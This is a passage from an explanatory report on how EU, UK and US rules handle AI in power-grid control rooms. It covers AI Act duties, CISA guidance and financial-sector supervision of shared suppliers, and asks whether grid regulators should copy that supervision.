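These guidelines won't be binding, and the draft of 19 May predates the amendment's final wording. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Secure Privacy. Lawyers have read the Act differently. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*, written for energy executives before the postponement, explains why energy companies' AI is often high-risk, while the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the draft's test "a narrow gateway".

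### What makers and users must do

The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, document how it works and make it keep logs. The system must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and people must be able to oversee it. The maker must check that the system meets these requirements before selling it, but for grid software it can do this without an outside body. These duties go further than NERC's rules on software changes, which cover only security.

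Users have lighter duties. A grid operator would have to follow the maker's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor its performance and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system caused a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, the maker would have to report it within two days of finding out. That wording may not cover a blackout that ends the same day, although the maker would still have to report one that caused death or serious injury.

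None of these duties requires anyone to find out how many operators use the same system. Makers must register high-risk grid software with national authorities, so each authority has a list of products but not necessarily of their users. A company that builds a product on someone else's model must also have a written agreement with the model's supplier about the information and technical access it needs, so it should at least know whose model it is selling.

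The rule on written agreements exempts free, open-source components unless they are general-purpose AI models. GridFM's models only do grid calculations, so they would probably be exempt. The exemption is less worrying because anyone can inspect their code and weights, but the rule would not entitle a company to further help if it needed it.

All these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new copies of the same model. An operator could buy a model in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and neither the maker nor the operator would have these duties. All the duties would apply to a competitor's new model. This could give older models a cost advantage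 and lead more operators to choose the same one.

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Many European grid operators are wholly or partly state-owned, but they may count as public authorities in some countries and not in others.

### Does anyone have to look across operators?

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind control-room assistants. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, protect the model against theft, report serious incidents and test the model, including with simulated attacks. These duties have applied since August 2025.

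The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm that can spread at scale through the products built on a model, and its introduction mentions disruption of critical sectors. A developer could therefore be expected to consider what would happen if many control rooms relied on its model. But it may sell access to software companies without knowing that their customers include grid operators. The EU's code of practice for these models (2025) also names four risks that developers must always assess (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), but shared dependence on one model is not among them.

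Demand, weather and power-flow models are far too small to reach the threshold, so their developers would have none of these duties. Yet a flaw in one of these models could affect more control rooms than a flaw in a language model.

Supervision is also divided between the Commission and national authorities. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority over many products whose maker also developed the underlying model, but the amendment excludes products for critical infrastructure, which national authorities supervise. If operators in ten countries used the same switching adviser, ten authorities could each examine it and find it acceptable. They can share what they learn, but the Act doesn't require any of them to assess what would happen if all ten copies failed together.

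Two sets of EU security rules come closer to assessing shared risks. The 2022 NIS2 directive requires energy companies to manage the security risks from their direct suppliers. It also lets national governments and the Commission assess a critical supply chain for the whole EU. The 2024 electricity cybersecurity code requires ENTSO-E and its counterpart for local networks to assess cyber risks to cross-border power flows, by region and for the EU as a whole.

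Those assessments would be a good place to ask which operators share an AI supplier, because the organisations that carry them out already know the grid. However, the assessments cover security, so they would include a hacked forecasting model but probably not a secure one that made wrong forecasts in record heat.

### Guidance from CISA and its partners

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint advice for companies that use AI in industrial control systems. The advice is voluntary, but some of it is more specific than the AI Act.

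It advises operators to use contracts to reduce their dependence on suppliers. A supplier should disclose where AI is built into its products and where the models run, and the operator should be able to switch AI features off. Operators should also ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. A supplier that discovers its AI can give improper advice should tell its customers. That last term would help most when control rooms share a model, because the supplier could warn all ten on the same day, provided it had found the fault.

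The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since problems can escalate before staff notice them. They advise operators to decide in advance how badly an AI system may perform before they return to conventional automation or manual control. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it.

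This is sound advice for a single company, and most of it would cost little. But it doesn't include finding out which models neighbouring companies use, so ten operators could follow it carefully and still all use the same one. Thapa and colleagues find that existing frameworks in general give infrastructure operators little help with models that a supplier controls.

### How finance supervises shared suppliers

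Banks have a similar problem with cloud computing. In October 2025, a large cloud outage affected numerous financial firms at once, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. A bank can check its own supplier but can't see how many other banks depend on the same one. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and the UK's critical third parties regime therefore let public authorities designate important suppliers and supervise them directly.

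| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Three EU financial authorities | The Treasury |
| Main grounds | Effect of a failure on financial services, and how hard the supplier is to replace | A failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it |
| Testing | Financial firms test their systems, and major ones also stage simulated attacks that can include suppliers | The supplier tests its own resilience and assesses itself |
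| Incident reports | The financial firm reports, within four hours of classifying an incident as major | The supplier reports major incidents |
| Suppliers designated | 19 | 4 |

DORA has applied since January 2025, and the authorities designated the first 19 critical technology suppliers that November. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists Bloomberg, IBM and the telecoms company Orange among them. The authorities chose the suppliers using registers in which every financial firm must record its technology contracts. They can inspect a designated supplier and fine it for refusing to cooperate, but they can only recommend changes to its services. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks stop using the supplier.

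The UK regime took longer. Parliament created the power to designate critical suppliers in 2023, regulators published the rules in November 2024, and the first designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. According to Tech Monitor, these companies must now run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) explains that the rules apply only to the services that matter to the financial system as a whole. The government expects to designate more suppliers over time.

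Neither original list included a company that mainly develops AI models, although Google and Microsoft develop them as part of their business. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that these regimes should cover such developers, because a bank's AI can meet every requirement of the AI Act and still leave the bank unable to operate if the supplier fails.

Shelby also faults the financial rules for mostly measuring how long a service is unavailable, because an AI model can keep answering on time while its answers get worse. Shelby proposes setting a limit for wrong answers as well as for outages, and switching to a fallback when the model exceeds the limit for wrong answers. The fallback counts only if the firm has staff who can run it and practises using it. Shelby illustrates the method with invented cases, so it has yet to be shown to work in a real bank.

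Grid operators could apply a limit on wrong answers more easily than banks can. A grid operator knows by the evening whether the day's demand forecast was right, while a bank may wait years to learn whether its model misjudged borrowers. For the ten operators, the limit could be a combined error of 3,000 megawatts, the size of their pooled reserve.

### Should grids copy the financial model?

A supervisor could find out from a supplier which operators use its model and which version each one runs, information that individual operators can't see. It could require notice of updates, have operators install them at different times and test the model at temperatures higher than any in its training data. Supervision would also help small utilities, which rarely have the bargaining power to demand these measures themselves.

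Joint supervision could save work too. If each of ENTSO-E's 40 members spent 20 staff-days a year checking the same supplier, the total would be 800 staff-days. A single joint examination could spend 200 staff-days, ten times as many as each separate check, and so be more thorough while still saving 600.

The strongest practical objection is that a grid can collapse within seconds, as Spain's did. A bank can often process delayed payments the next day, and a central bank can lend it money in the meantime, but a regulator cannot supply the power a grid is missing. Incident reports would come too late to stop a blackout, though they could still prevent a second one. A regime for grids should therefore put more effort into testing models before operators install them.

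The physics of a grid makes that testing harder. In the earlier example of bad switching advice, the voltage became dangerous only because ten control rooms acted together. An inspector examining the model at the supplier's office would miss this without a simulation of the whole grid, and only grid operators and reliability coordinators have the data for one. The supervisor's territory should also match the interconnection. A national supervisor would suit Britain, which has its own alternating-current grid, but continental Europe's grid extends beyond the EU, and North America's eastern and western grids cross the border with Canada.

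Supervising a forecasting supplier is also less urgent than supervising a company whose software controls switches or batteries in many areas, because relays work without a forecast.

Market structure is a further difficulty. Financial regulators mostly supervise very large companies, while a company that sells forecasts to grids may be small. If it had ten customers that each paid €300,000 a year, supervision costs of €1 million would take a third of its annual revenue, but only a tiny share of a large cloud company's. Some small suppliers would leave the market, and grid operators would depend on even fewer companies. Freely downloadable models such as GridFM's may have no supplier to designate. Many AI weather models depend on data from ECMWF, an intergovernmental organisation that a national energy regulator could not easily supervise.

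Britain has already considered extending the idea beyond finance. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, included a power to designate critical suppliers to essential services such as energy. Like the EU's security rules, the bill targeted cyber risks and would be less useful against an accidental forecasting error. In the United States, Congress would probably have to pass a new law, because the existing one doesn't cover software suppliers.

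Grid regulators would do best to copy the register of contracts first. Europe has so few transmission operators that regulators could compile a list of their AI tools in weeks. They could leave designation until the list showed that many operators on one interconnection used the same company's control software. The list should include models that operators download and run themselves, which would not appear in a register of contracts.
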